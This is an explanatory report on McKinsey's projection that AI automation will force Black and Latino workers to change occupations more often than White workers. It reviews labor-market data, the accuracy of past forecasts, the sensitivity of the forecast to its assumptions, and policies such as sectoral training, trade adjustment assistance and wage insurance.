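Brynjolfsson and colleagues report results by sex and region, but not by race. Employment fell more steeply on average for young women than for young men.

The overall result can't show which racial group lost the most, because the racial makeup of the affected occupations differs widely. Software development and customer support both lost young workers. Black and Latino workers hold few software jobs but are overrepresented in customer service, so a fall in customer service hiring would affect them more than a fall in software hiring.

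In occupations with few college graduates, employment in AI-exposed jobs lagged for workers up to age 30, not just for those under 26. This suggests that experience may protect workers without degrees less than those with degrees. Black and Latino workers are less likely than White workers to have a degree, so the effects could reach further up the age range for some of them.

Yin and Ogut did compare racial groups, but their estimates depend too heavily on the choice of exposure scores to establish a racial gap.

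### Who would have held the missing white-collar jobs?

A November 2026 report found that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if pre-pandemic growth had continued. The report is by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The researchers extended the 2005–2019 trend to the present, which gave about 33.4 million jobs, compared with an actual 31.9 million (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

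White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the shortfall to a lack of hiring rather than layoffs. This matches the Stanford finding about young workers.

The size of the shortfall depends on the trend it is measured against and on which jobs count as white-collar. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, had earlier estimated a shortfall twice as large. He counted jobs in finance, information, and professional and business services, and about 2 million of the missing jobs were in professional and business services. That sector can include office cleaners, security guards and temporary workers as well as consultants and accountants.

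AI is only one possible cause. Irwin and Brown also mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom. But Levanon notes that employment in these industries was back on its old trend by late 2022 and fell below it afterward, which is hard to explain by the end of the boom alone. Output in white-collar industries also kept growing as employment shrank, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). AI could produce that pattern, but so could other ways of getting more work from fewer people.

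Irwin and Brown give no figures by race. More than half of Asian workers have management or professional jobs, compared with more than 40% of White workers, about 35% of Black workers and about a quarter of Latino workers. White and Asian workers have therefore probably lost more jobs to the shortfall, relative to their numbers, than Black and Latino workers.

Black workers hold 9% of management jobs. As a rough illustration, if they would have held 9% of the missing jobs, they have about 135,000 fewer jobs than they otherwise would. If their share of the missing jobs would have matched their share of the whole workforce, the shortfall is about 190,000.

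Black professionals may still have done worse than their White colleagues. Urban Market Analytics' *5 Changes in Black Employment* (2026), an infographic based on federal survey data, reports that the number of Black managers and professionals fell by nearly half a million between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, which would be roughly one in fifteen. But average total Black employment rose slightly, from 20.7 million in 2024 to 20.8 million in 2025, so either many of these people moved into other kinds of work or the survey overstates the loss. Federal job cuts could also have contributed, and the figures do not separate jobs exposed to AI from other jobs.

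### What has happened to the occupations McKinsey expects to shrink?

These occupations show no sign yet of a broad collapse, but the data are too coarse to rule out declines in the smallest ones. The monthly jobs report counts jobs by industry, not by detailed occupation, and the federal survey's annual figures for 2026 are not out yet. Monthly figures for mail sorters would be unreliable anyway, because the household survey's sample of about 60,000 households would include only about 20 such workers.

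The payroll records offer an indirect check. Brynjolfsson and colleagues place dishwashers, packaging machine operators and people who move freight by hand in the least exposed fifth of occupations. Cashiers, stock clerks and mail clerks outside the Postal Service are in the next fifth. Between late 2022 and June 2026, combined employment in the three least exposed fifths grew in every age group, by between 5% and 16%.

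This does not show that each occupation grew, because the same groups include nursing assistants and electricians, whose growth could hide a fall in the number of packers. The sample also overstates national growth, because it includes only firms that stayed in business and used ADP throughout. Total employment in the sample grew by 6.3%, about twice as fast as national payrolls.

Employment also changed little in November 2026 in retail and in transportation and warehousing, where Black and Latino workers are concentrated, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Couriers and messengers lost 22,000 jobs but had gained 18,000 the month before. Financial activities, a white-collar industry, had lost 129,000 jobs since May 2025.

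So far, the weakness is mostly in office work, where language models are most useful. The racial gap McKinsey projects depends partly on robots taking over physical work, which may come later.

Even a clear fall in postal jobs would not necessarily be due to AI. The Postal Service now handles less than half as much first-class mail as in 2001, when people still sent most bills and letters on paper. To attribute a decline to automation, researchers would have to show that the number of sorters fell faster than the amount of mail.

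### What would show the gap emerging, and when?

A racial gap from AI is unlikely to be visible in unemployment rates. McKinsey's projection implies a gap of 1.3 percentage points that would build up over ten years, at about 0.13 points a year. If everyone who needed a new occupation spent six months unemployed, the gap in unemployment would widen by less than 0.1 points. Black unemployment rose by ten times as much between August and September 2026.

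Counts of workers by occupation would give an earlier signal. Mail sorters are a good test because McKinsey expects more than half of their jobs to disappear by 2035, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects only a small decline. The table shows how far employment would have fallen since 2025 if it declined at a steady rate.

| Year | If McKinsey is right | If the bureau is right |
|---|---|---|
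| 2028 | At least 19% | 3% |
| 2030 | At least 29% | 4% |

The American Community Survey has a large enough sample to distinguish these paths. Its results usually come out the following autumn, so the 2028 figures would be available in late 2029. A small fall by then would not disprove McKinsey's projection, since employers might adopt automation slowly at first.

A drop in the number of mail sorters and packers would show that the jobs are disappearing, but not what happened to the people who held them. To find that out, researchers need to follow workers from one occupation to the next and compare the results by race. The federal survey of displaced workers records both the lost job and the new one. If it keeps to its two-year schedule, the next round will be in January 2028 and will cover job losses from 2025 to 2027. That round may include too few Black and Latino workers in any one occupation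 to give a precise answer.

*What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Monroe, 2026) reviews the federal data on AI and work. The Census Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators cover hiring by race and industry, but not by occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say researchers would ideally have frequent records of every job in the country, with each worker's age and occupation. Testing McKinsey's racial gap would also require each worker's race. Without such records, researchers would have to combine several years of survey data, so a clear answer is unlikely before about 2030.

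## How reliable is a projection to 2035?

McKinsey's projection is more reliable about the direction of the racial gap than about its size. The firm forecast in 2019, 2021 and 2026 that automation would affect Black and Latino workers more than White workers. But all three forecasts came from the same firm and used similar methods, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Modest errors in the assumptions could double the 20% gap or erase it.

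The national total is uncertain too. McKinsey now expects employers to automate far more work than it expected in 2023, yet it projects fewer occupational transitions per year.

### McKinsey's forecasts since 2019

The 2019 figures in the table come from *The future of work in black America*. The 2021 figures come from McKinsey Global Institute's *The future of work after COVID‑19*, and the July 2023 figures come from its *Generative AI and the future of work in America*. McKinsey published *The impact of generative AI on Black communities* in December 2023.

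| Published | Period | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | To 2030 | Jobs potentially lost to automation | Latino 25.5%, Black 23.1%, White 22.4%, Asian 21.7% |
| February 2021 | 2018–2030 | Occupational transitions | 17 million; Black and Latino workers 1.1 times as likely as White workers |
| July 2023 | 2022–2030 | Occupational transitions | 11.8 million; low-paid workers up to 14 times as likely as the highest-paid |
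| December 2023 | 2022 data | Workers in occupations with over 75% automation potential | Black 24%, White 20% |
| September and November 2026 | 2025–2035 | Occupational transitions | 11 million; Black and Latino workers 1.2 times as likely as White workers; low-paid workers 7.6 times as likely as high-paid |

The 2019 rates measure the work automation removes before new demand replaces any of it. They are therefore comparable with the displaced hours in the 2026 forecast, but not with the 20% gap in transitions. If employers automate the same share of hours in every racial group, the two forecasts give these ratios to White workers:

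| | Jobs lost, 2019 forecast | Hours displaced, 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Latino | 1.14 | 1.11 |
| Black | 1.03 | 1.08 |
| Asian | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The groups rank in the same order in both projections, although the technology changed enormously between them. In 2019 the gap between Black and White workers was only 0.7 percentage points. McKinsey wrote that the differences could mean the loss of about 132,000 Black jobs. That must be the excess over the White rate, since 0.7% of roughly 19 million Black workers is about 132,000, while the full 23.1% rate for Black workers would be more than 4 million jobs.

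The closest comparison for the gap in transitions is between the 2021 and 2026 forecasts. The increase in the ratio from 1.1 to 1.2 could be partly due to rounding, since 1.1 might be rounded from 1.14 and "about 20%" might be rounded from 1.16. The 2021 forecast also included the effects of remote work and online shopping after the pandemic.

The December 2023 figures of 24% and 20% also happen to have a ratio of 1.2, but they describe what technology could do, not how many people would have to leave their occupations.

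The fall in the pay ratio from 14 in 2023 to 7.6 in 2026 does not show that low-paid workers' prospects improved. The 2023 ratio was for the second-lowest fifth of earners, who made $30,800 to $38,200, while the ratio for the lowest fifth was 10. The 2026 ratio compares "lower-wage" with "higher-wage" workers, who may be different groups. Such ratios also depend heavily on how many well-paid workers need to change occupation, which is a small number. If 14% of low-paid workers and 1% of the highest-paid had to change, the ratio would be 14. If the share of the highest-paid rose to 2%, the ratio would fall to 7 with no change for low-paid workers.

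### More automation, fewer transitions

Before generative AI, McKinsey expected employers to automate 21.5% of US work hours by 2030. In July 2023 it raised that figure to 29.5%, and in 2026 it projected more than half by 2035. Yet the projected number of occupational transitions fell from about 1.5 million a year in the 2023 forecast to 1.1 million in the 2026 one.

A change in method probably explains part of the fall. In 2023, McKinsey Global Institute modeled how the mix of jobs would change and took total employment from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose projections assume full employment in 2030. The total in the 2026 study depends as much on how often automation replaces workers and how fast demand grows as on what AI can do.

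McKinsey also seems to have changed how it counts past transitions. In 2023 it estimated 8.6 million shifts between occupations from 2019 to 2022, or about 2.9 million a year. In its 2026 study, it estimated 788,000 moves a year into a different field over the same period. The earlier count includes moves within a field, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. McKinsey expected about three-quarters of the transitions in its 2023 forecast to cross fields. Three-quarters of 2.9 million would be about 2.2 million, almost three times the newer figure.

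How dramatic a forecast sounds depends partly on what it is compared with. McKinsey (2024) described almost 12 million US transitions by 2030 as "in line with the prepandemic norm". Two years later, Ramírez and colleagues projected fewer transitions per year but wrote that the change might require "the largest and most sustained workforce transformation in US history".

In the 2023 version, McKinsey estimated both historical counts from net declines in each occupation, minus estimated retirements, rather than by following people between jobs. It may have done the same in 2026.

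### The $43 billion wealth estimate

In December 2023, McKinsey estimated that generative AI could widen the wealth gap between Black and White households by $43 billion a year by 2045. The estimate does not depend on who loses a job. It divides the wealth AI might create in the proportions in which Americans hold wealth today:

1. Generative AI creates about $7 trillion a year worldwide, of which almost $2 trillion goes to the United States.
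2. Nearly $500 billion of that becomes household wealth, an average of $3,400 per household.
3. If Black households gained as much as the average household, they would receive about $70 billion.
4. At their present share of the country's wealth, they would receive $27 billion.

The $43 billion is the difference between the last two amounts, which appear in McKinsey's *Gen AI and the racial wealth gap*. It works out to about $2,100 a year for each Black household. The calculation compares Black households with the average household. Comparing them with White households, which hold more than the average, would give a larger gap.

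The projected growth in the gap is proportional to the amount of wealth AI is assumed to create, which is the most speculative part of the calculation. If AI created half as much, the gap would grow by $21.5 billion a year instead. The new wealth could also be distributed differently from wealth today. If most of it went to shareholders, for example, Black households might receive less than $27 billion.

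### How have the earlier forecasts turned out?

None of the earlier forecasts has reached its end date of 2030, but some of the occupations they named have already changed.

**Cashiers.** In July 2023, McKinsey projected a loss of 630,000 cashier jobs by 2030. The direction looks right, since the federal household survey counted more than 3 million cashiers in 2019 and 2.5 million in 2025. The causes include online shopping and self-checkout machines, neither of which requires generative AI. Axios' *Low-wage earners are 14 times more likely to lose jobs to AI* cited self-checkout machines as an early sign of the trend.

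McKinsey projected 1.6 million fewer clerks and 710,000 fewer administrative assistants by 2030. It had already estimated 443,000 shifts out of general office clerk jobs between 2019 and 2022. The fall in white-collar employment since 2023 fits the forecast, although researchers have not established how much of it AI caused.

McKinsey's 2021 forecast for food service was too pessimistic. McKinsey expected food service and customer service to lose a combined 4.3 million jobs by 2030. But by September 2023, employment in restaurants and bars had returned to its February 2020 level, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. McKinsey had warned in 2021 that its results could be too high if people went back to shopping and dining in person. In July 2023, it projected that food service would lose only 2% of its jobs by 2030, or about 270,000.

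McKinsey's outlook for transportation jobs has changed more than once. In 2019 it named truck drivers among the workers automation was most likely to affect. In 2021 it expected nearly 800,000 more transportation jobs by 2030, and in 2023 it projected growth of 9%. In 2026 it listed transportation and logistics among the fields with the most declining employment. The categories differ somewhat, since in 2023 McKinsey counted people who move freight and stock by hand as production workers, but it expected production work to shrink by only 1%.

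The racial gap depends heavily on transportation. Black workers are about 21% more likely than White workers to be in the three broad fields where McKinsey now expects most of the decline. Without transportation and material moving, the other two fields employ 19.6% of Black workers, 18.2% of Latino workers and 18.9% of White workers. Black workers would then be only 4% more likely than White workers to be in a declining field, and Latino workers slightly less likely. If McKinsey was right about transportation in 2023 and is wrong now, much of the 20% gap could disappear.

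Other forecasts besides McKinsey's have had trouble with timing. In their 2013 study, Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Thirteen years later, unemployment was 4.0%. Frey and Osborne were estimating what machines could do rather than what employers would do, but many people read the figure as a forecast of job losses.

Some estimates of automation risk were too high partly because they treated each occupation as a single job. *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (2017), by Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, compared two ways of estimating the risk for US workers. The share of jobs at high risk was 38% when the paper assumed that everyone in an occupation did the same work, but 9% when it used data on the tasks individual workers did. Many people in supposedly automatable occupations also did things that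 machines could not.

del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, reviewed the newer research on generative AI. They note that AI caused similar alarm in the 2010s without widespread effects on employment. Their main criticism of exposure measures is that they show whether automation is feasible but ignore the economic, legal and social factors that determine how fast employers adopt it.

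McKinsey's model avoids part of this criticism because it includes adoption, but it may still miss how people and employers respond. The 2021 version, for instance, did not model changes in wages. If thousands of displaced clerks compete for warehouse jobs, warehouse wages may fall, making robots a worse investment. Similarly, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that models comparing the economy before and after a change leave out the unemployment and mismatched skills in between.

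### Which way could the 20% be wrong?

In simplified form, the racial comparison is a weighted sum:

share of a group needing a new occupation = sum over shrinking occupations of (share of the group in the occupation × share of its jobs lost)

The first term comes from Census surveys and is fairly accurate for large occupations. The second is a forecast. If McKinsey overestimates job losses by the same proportion in every shrinking occupation, its national total is too high but the 20% stays the same. If it is wrong about particular occupations, as it may be about transportation, the 20% changes too.

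The formula also depends on three assumptions about workers and employers.

**The projection holds each group's present mix of occupations fixed.** This probably makes the gap look too large. Young Black and Latino workers are more likely to have degrees than their parents were, so more of them may enter growing occupations before 2035. In the earlier example, 36% of group A and 30% of group B worked in a shrinking occupation, which made group A 20% likelier to need a new one. If group A's share fell to 33%, the gap would halve to 10%.

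The racial mix of occupations could also change in ways that increase Black workers' risk. Their share of letter carrier jobs rose from 15% to 27% in three decades. In December 2023, McKinsey wrote that Black workers were "increasingly overrepresented" in four of the five occupational groups most at risk of automation. In a 2019 report, it also warned that workers of other races might move into the growing occupations where many Black people now work, such as health aide jobs.

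**Everyone in an occupation does the same tasks.** It is unclear which way this one biases the result. Take the invented billing occupation, where automation displaces 20% of the work, growth adds 8%, and 12% of workers have to leave. Suppose Black representatives handle more of the routine calls, so that automation displaces 22% of their work. If employers cut the people whose tasks disappear, 14% of Black representatives have to leave. If the same happened in every shrinking occupation, a 20% gap would become 40%:

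1.2 × 14 ÷ 12 = 1.4

If Black representatives instead spent more time with angry customers, and automation displaced only 18% of their work, 10% would have to leave and the gap would disappear (1.2 × 10 ÷ 12 = 1.0). A difference of two hours in every hundred is therefore enough to change the result. The federal occupation descriptions that McKinsey uses have only one list of tasks per occupation, so they cannot show whether workers of different races spend different amounts of time on each task.

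The projection assumes that **employers cut jobs without regard to race**, which probably makes the gap look too small. If Black workers were 25% more likely than White colleagues in the same occupation to lose their jobs when employers cut staff, a 20% gap would become 50% (1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5). That could happen because of discrimination, or because employers laid off the newest staff first and Black workers had been hired more recently. Brookings found a wider racial gap in past job losses, which is consistent with this but also reflects differences in occupation and industry. Seniority rules can narrow the gap where Black workers have long service, as many do in the Postal Service.

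Latino workers are younger on average, so a smaller share of them will retire by 2035. If McKinsey applies one retirement rate to everyone in an occupation, it will underestimate how many Latino workers will have to change occupations.

### What if AI advances faster or slower?

Forecasts of AI's effects on work can go out of date within a couple of years. In December 2023, McKinsey estimated that generative AI might be able to do about half of certain better-paid jobs that do not require a degree sometime between 2030 and 2060. Terrence Cummings, an executive at the education benefits company Guild, told Workshift that this timeline was too conservative. Less than two years later, McKinsey estimated that existing technology could in principle already automate 57% of all US work hours.

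Specialists still disagreed in 2026 about how AI would affect work. The *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026) from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, described "a great degree of directional uncertainty" about those effects. In November, Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) also called the pace and size of job losses uncertain.

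Faster automation would force more people in every group to change occupation, but it could reduce the relative gap between groups. In the example of groups A and B, this could happen because automation displaces 60% of the automated hours in the shrinking occupation and 30% everywhere else, where growth can replace up to 6% of the work.

| Hours automated | Group A needing a new occupation | Group B needing a new occupation | Ratio | Difference |
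|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2% | 1.8% | 1.20 | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 4.3% | 3.6% | 1.20 | 0.7 points |
| 40% | 12.5% | 11.4% | 1.09 | 1.1 points |

At 40% automation, every occupation loses more work than growth replaces, so people in both groups have to leave jobs that used to be safe. This lowers the ratio between the two groups' rates of job change, but the difference in percentage points still grows. A future study might report that Black and Latino workers are 10% likelier to need a new occupation, instead of 20%, even though more of them had to change.

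The projection also depends on how quickly robots advance relative to software. As before, suppose employers automate 55% of hours in each group and robots do a third of the physical work. Latino workers would then lose about 2.2 more of every 100 hours to displacement than White workers would. If robots instead did two-thirds, and software did as much as before, the difference would almost double to 4.3 hours. If AI also became good enough to replace more professionals, so that White workers' automated hours were displaced at the Latino rate of 41%, the difference would shrink to 1.8 hours.

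The projection would no longer be meaningful if machines could do nearly all paid work by 2035, because workers can change occupations only if another occupation needs them. McKinsey's 2021 and 2023 forecasts assumed full employment in 2030, and its 2026 forecast includes new demand equivalent to about 41 million jobs. If AI and robots met most of that demand, displaced workers of every race might find no growing occupation to enter. Their savings and public support would then matter more than their retraining options.

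Slow adoption would cause fewer problems for the model. The national total would fall toward the low end of McKinsey's range, and the racial gap would probably narrow if adoption were slow because robots lagged.

### McKinsey's interests and methods

McKinsey sells advice on using AI, so it benefits when executives believe that AI is powerful and that they need help adopting it. Its research often supports both beliefs. NTD reported McKinsey's estimate that AI could add up to $2.9 trillion a year to the US economy by 2030 if companies redesign entire workflows, which is work consultants do. The same study had a reassuring message for employees, which Lichtenberg (2025) reported under the headline *McKinsey explains why AI won't take your job*.

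This interest could lead McKinsey to overestimate how fast employers will automate work or how easily the economy will create new jobs. It gives the firm less reason to exaggerate a racial gap. However, the institute behind the 20% figure exists to study economic mobility among Black, Latino and rural Americans, so it is more likely to look for such gaps and publicize them.

The McKinsey Global Institute says its work is independent. It states in its 2021 report that no business or government commissioned or paid for the report, and that the report does not aim to promote clients' interests. Outside economists, including the Nobel laureate Christopher Pissarides, advised on the report and reviewed it.

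McKinsey publishes a good deal about its methods. The 2021 report explains how the researchers rated more than 2,000 work activities across about 800 occupations. That report, the 2026 study and McKinsey's *A new future of work* (2024) all have technical appendices. Much of the underlying data is public, but the 2019 racial forecast used what McKinsey called a "new and proprietary data set", which outsiders could not check in the same way.

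To reproduce the 20% figure, an outside researcher would need McKinsey's projected change in labor demand for each of the roughly 900 occupations in the 2026 report. Public census data could provide the racial makeup of most of them. The researcher could then see how much of the gap comes from transportation, and recalculate the gap using the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections for the same occupations.

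## What could narrow the gap?

The strongest evidence supports training for particular jobs that local employers need to fill. In randomized trials, it raised earnings for Black and Latino participants, sometimes for years. General retraining for displaced workers has a mixed record. Most employers who dropped degree requirements hired almost as many graduates as before.

Many of these remedies would help workers of every race. They could reduce the number of people in difficulty without changing the 20% figure, which depends on which occupations shrink and who works in them.

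For the whole workforce, McKinsey recommends building new routes between occupations, teaching new skills and lowering the barriers between declining and growing jobs, according to Ramírez and colleagues. Jan Shelly, the lead author of McKinsey's 2023 report on Black communities, told Fortune (2024) that AI need not widen the racial wealth gap, but companies and leaders would have to intervene to prevent it.

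A worker in a shrinking occupation can lose their job, lack the credential that better jobs require, find that the available jobs pay less, or find no openings nearby. Few remedies address more than one or two of these problems.

### Slowing or redirecting automation

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts policy ideas into four groups. *Brakes* slow the automation of jobs, *steers* influence the choices of employers and workers, *buffers* reduce the harm from losing a job, and *shifts* change the role of paid work or who owns the wealth AI creates. Brookings recommends combining them because nobody knows how fast or how unevenly AI will displace workers. Brakes, for example, allow more time to respond but do not prepare anyone for a new job.

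Policies that slow automation, and some that redirect it, address the loss of work itself. In 2025 Illinois prohibited the use of AI in place of community college faculty and mental health professionals. Several states require human judgment in sensitive decisions, such as whether a patient qualifies for an insurance benefit.

These laws would do little for the workers whose jobs account for the racial gap McKinsey projects, since none protects mail sorters, packers or dishwashers. If states protected only professional jobs, they could widen the gap, because White and Asian workers hold more of those jobs. Bills to keep human drivers in commercial trucks would be more relevant. Brookings lists such proposals among bills pending in New York, Maine, Texas, Connecticut and other states.

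Tax changes could also affect physical jobs. The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson want the tax code to treat labor and capital more evenly. A warehouse that employs a packer pays payroll tax on the wages, while one that buys a packing robot can deduct its cost. Taxing labor and capital more evenly would make some robots a worse investment, though it could also raise costs for customers.

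The same economists want governments to encourage "pro-worker AI", which Brookings' *Building pro-worker AI* defines as technology that makes human skills and expertise more valuable. A tool that helps a nursing assistant spot an infection early would qualify. Such a tool is harder to imagine for hand packing, where making workers faster mostly means that the warehouse needs fewer of them.

The Economic Policy Institute (2026) rejects the focus on technology and blames inequality mainly on employers' excess power. It recommends stronger unions, better social insurance and low unemployment. Unions already protect many postal workers, but fewer than 6% of private-sector workers belong to one.

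Low unemployment narrows the gap between Black and White unemployment rates in percentage points, as it did between 2010 and 2022, but the Black rate stayed at nearly twice the White rate.

### Training for a particular industry

Sectoral training prepares people for specific jobs in one industry, such as computer support or nursing. The programs usually screen applicants, teach technical and workplace skills, and work with employers who are hiring. They address the skills gap, the credential barrier and low pay.

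*Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, by the economists Lawrence Katz and Jonathan Roth, with Richard Hendra and Kelsey Schaberg of the research organization MDRC, reviews four randomized evaluations of training programs. Each compared applicants admitted by lottery with those turned away. Those admitted earned 14% to 39% more in the year after training, mostly because they got better-paid jobs rather than because more of them were working.

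| Program | Participants in the trial | Gain compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Three programs in Boston, New York and Milwaukee | 1,286 jobseekers | 29% higher earnings in the second year |
| WorkAdvance, at four providers | About 2,600 low-income adults | About 26% higher second-year earnings at the best provider, no clear gain at the weakest |
| Year Up | 2,544 people aged 18 to 24, mostly Black or Latino | About $1,900 more per quarter soon after the program |
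| Project QUEST, San Antonio | 410 adults, mostly Latino, training for healthcare jobs | About $5,000 more in the ninth year |

*Tuning In to Local Labor Markets* (2010), the evaluation of the first three programs, found that both Black and Latino participants gained. The trial was too small to show precisely whether they gained more or less than others, so it supports using such programs but does not establish that they narrow a racial gap by themselves.

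Project QUEST most closely matches the move McKinsey has in mind, from low-paid work into healthcare. While participants studied at community colleges, the program paid for their tuition and books, and counselors met with them regularly.

The results may not carry over to everyone who needs a new occupation. Year Up served young adults, while a displaced mail sorter may be 50 and used to earning $56,000. The programs were also selective. WorkAdvance enrolled only about one in five applicants, partly because the others lacked the reading or math skills they needed or faced other obstacles to finishing the course.

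Another difficulty is the cost of training so many workers. Year Up cost about $28,000 per participant. At that price, training the 9.5 million or so workers who lack a direct pathway, out of 11 million in McKinsey's base case, would cost $266 billion, or about $27 billion a year for ten years. The main federal training grants to states came to about $3 billion a year in the mid-2020s. However, many workers would need only a much cheaper course, and employers paid more than half of Year Up's costs.

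A program that works for 400 people might work less well for 40,000. If every displaced cashier in a city trained as a medical assistant, they would compete for the same openings.

Limited English and a lack of internet access can keep people out of training. The UCLA Latino Policy and Politics Institute identified both obstacles in *On the Frontlines* (2025), its study of Latino workers in California's most automatable jobs. A course taught online and only in English would do little for some of the packers and dishwashers McKinsey expects to need new work.

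Some training efforts are meant to bring Black and Latino workers into the AI industry. *Some in NY fret about being hit by the AI bus* (Higgins, 2026) reports on the Latino AI Summit, one of several such efforts in New York. These efforts could help address the smaller share of Black and Latino workers in the fields where McKinsey expects AI investment to concentrate. But few displaced dishwashers will become AI developers, and general AI courses do not teach patient care or wiring. Brookings calls broad AI literacy very important but quite limited as a response to job loss.

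### Federal retraining for displaced workers

Ordinary federal retraining has had weaker results. In a large trial that began in 2011, the research firm Mathematica randomly assigned jobseekers in 28 local areas to different levels of help under the Workforce Investment Act, then the main federal job training law. One-on-one help from staff, such as career counseling, raised earnings. Adding access to training funds did not raise them further within 30 months.

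The training may still have helped. Many people without access to the money found training elsewhere, which made the groups more alike. People also earn less while they study, so 30 months may be too short to see the full benefit. But the trial gives little reason to expect training vouchers alone to get millions of people into better occupations.

Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition, resembles what a program for AI job losses might look like. It offered up to about two years of training and extended unemployment benefits. Studies of it disagree:

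- **Mathematica (2012)** compared participants with similar displaced workers. In the fourth year after losing their jobs, participants earned about $3,300 less.
- **Benjamin Hyman (2018)**, an economist, used the fact that some government investigators approved more applications than others. Workers whose cases went to lenient investigators earned about $50,000 more over ten years than they otherwise would have, although the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end.

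Hyman's estimate is probably the better guide to the program's effect. People who expected to find work quickly had less reason to enroll in long training, so the participants in Mathematica's study may have had worse job prospects in ways the data did not record. This self-selection is less of a concern in Hyman's study because workers did not choose their investigator.

The program also missed many of the people it was meant for, according to a history by Equitable Growth (2026). Equitable Growth recommends that any help for workers displaced by AI match the size of the disruption, arrive quickly and let workers choose their own direction. Its *Five policy planks* also argues that uncertainty about job losses is no excuse for delay.

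Proving why a worker lost a job would be particularly difficult. Trade Adjustment Assistance required evidence that trade had contributed to the layoffs, and it stopped admitting new groups of workers in 2022 when its authorization lapsed. A program for workers displaced by AI with a similar rule could turn away a mail sorter because people send fewer letters, even if sorting machines had also improved. Basing eligibility on falling employment in an occupation would avoid the need to prove the cause.

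GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* recommends that the government explore an adjustment program that can grow with job losses, track moves between occupations and assess the effects on vulnerable groups. That would also produce some of the data needed to test McKinsey's projection of a racial gap.

Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) acknowledges that if AI could replace human labor across most of the economy, training and job matching might not restore full employment, even at the largest realistic scale. Governments would then have to consider how quickly companies deploy AI.

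### Degree requirements and licenses

Dropping a degree requirement costs much less than putting someone through college. It also addresses the larger part of the credential barrier, because more growing jobs require a degree by employers' choice than by law. It should help Black and Latino workers more than White workers on average, because about four in ten White adults have a bachelor's degree, compared with roughly three in ten Black adults and two in ten Latino adults.

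Removing degree requirements from job advertisements has so far had little effect on hiring. In *Skills-Based Hiring* (2024), researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and Harvard Business School examined about 11,300 roles for which large companies had removed these requirements. The share of new hires without a degree rose by an average of 3.5 percentage points. Across the economy, the change benefited fewer than 1 in 700 new hires.

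Companies varied widely around the average. About 37% raised the share of workers they hired without degrees by nearly a fifth. Another 45% hired much as before, and 18% made early progress but then went back to hiring graduates. A hiring manager choosing between two candidates for a project management job may still prefer the one with a degree unless the company provides another way to judge them, such as a work sample.

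The study counted workers without degrees, not workers of each race. Even a company that hires more of them could choose mainly White applicants.

Licensing is a legal barrier, so employers cannot remove it by themselves. *Economic Stabilizers*, an article in the newsletter The Job, lists licensing reform, training grants and wage insurance as Anthropic's proposals for a less severe rise in unemployment. States could shorten required courses, recognize licenses from elsewhere or stop rejecting applicants for old convictions unrelated to the work.

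However, easier entry does not always help Black workers. In *Job Market Signaling through Occupational Licensing*, Peter Blair and Bobby Chung found that racial pay gaps were smaller among licensed workers than among unlicensed ones. They argue that employers rely less on race to judge an applicant's ability when the applicant has a license. If a state abolished a license, some Black workers who held it could lose an advantage.

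States can avoid that risk by keeping the license but making it easier to get or transfer. Janna Johnson and Morris Kleiner (2020) found that people in occupations with state-specific licensing exams moved between states 7% less than people in other occupations. They found no such effect where the exam was national. Recognizing other states' licenses could therefore help people in occupations with a state exam, such as electricians in many states, move to where there are more openings. It would probably do less for licensed practical nurses, who take a national exam, and nothing for a cashier who still has to earn a first license.

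### Replacing lost income

Income support gives people time to train or look for work, which matters more for households with little saved. It does not create jobs or remove credential requirements.

Unemployment insurance is the main program of this kind. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* favors expanding it over inventing something new, because all 50 states already have it and payments rise automatically when people lose jobs. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* stresses its limits. The benefits replace only part of a worker's wages, and in most states they last up to 26 weeks, about half the length of a practical nursing course.

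Elira Kuka and Bryan Stuart (2021) found that Black workers who left or lost a job were 24% less likely than White workers to receive benefits from the program. Most of the difference arose because, among workers who were probably eligible, a smaller share of Black workers received benefits.

Unemployment benefits replace about 18% less of former wages for Black applicants than for White applicants, counting rejected claims as zero. Daphné Skandalis, Ioana Marinescu and Maxim Massenkoff calculated that differences between state rules account for about 8 points of that gap. States with larger Black populations tend to have stricter rules.

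A race-neutral national minimum would therefore help Black workers more than White workers. It could close at most just under half of the gap among applicants, and it would not help people who never applied.

*Wage insurance* tops up the pay of displaced workers who take a lower-paid job. Trade Adjustment Assistance offered it to workers aged 50 and over, paying half the difference between the old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive (2024) compared workers just above and below the age limit. Eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years and increased earnings by about $18,000 over four years. Extra tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits covered the cost.

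A mail sorter who becomes a home health aide would earn about $21,600 less a year. The insurance would replace half of that loss, or $10,800 a year, so it would reach its $10,000 limit after about 11 months. Over two years, the sorter would have 71% of their former income, compared with 62% without the insurance.

A dishwasher who became a home health aide might receive nothing from wage insurance, because the new job would usually pay no less than the old one. The insurance therefore suits postal workers, many of them Black, better than it suits the low-paid workers who make up most of McKinsey's 11 million.

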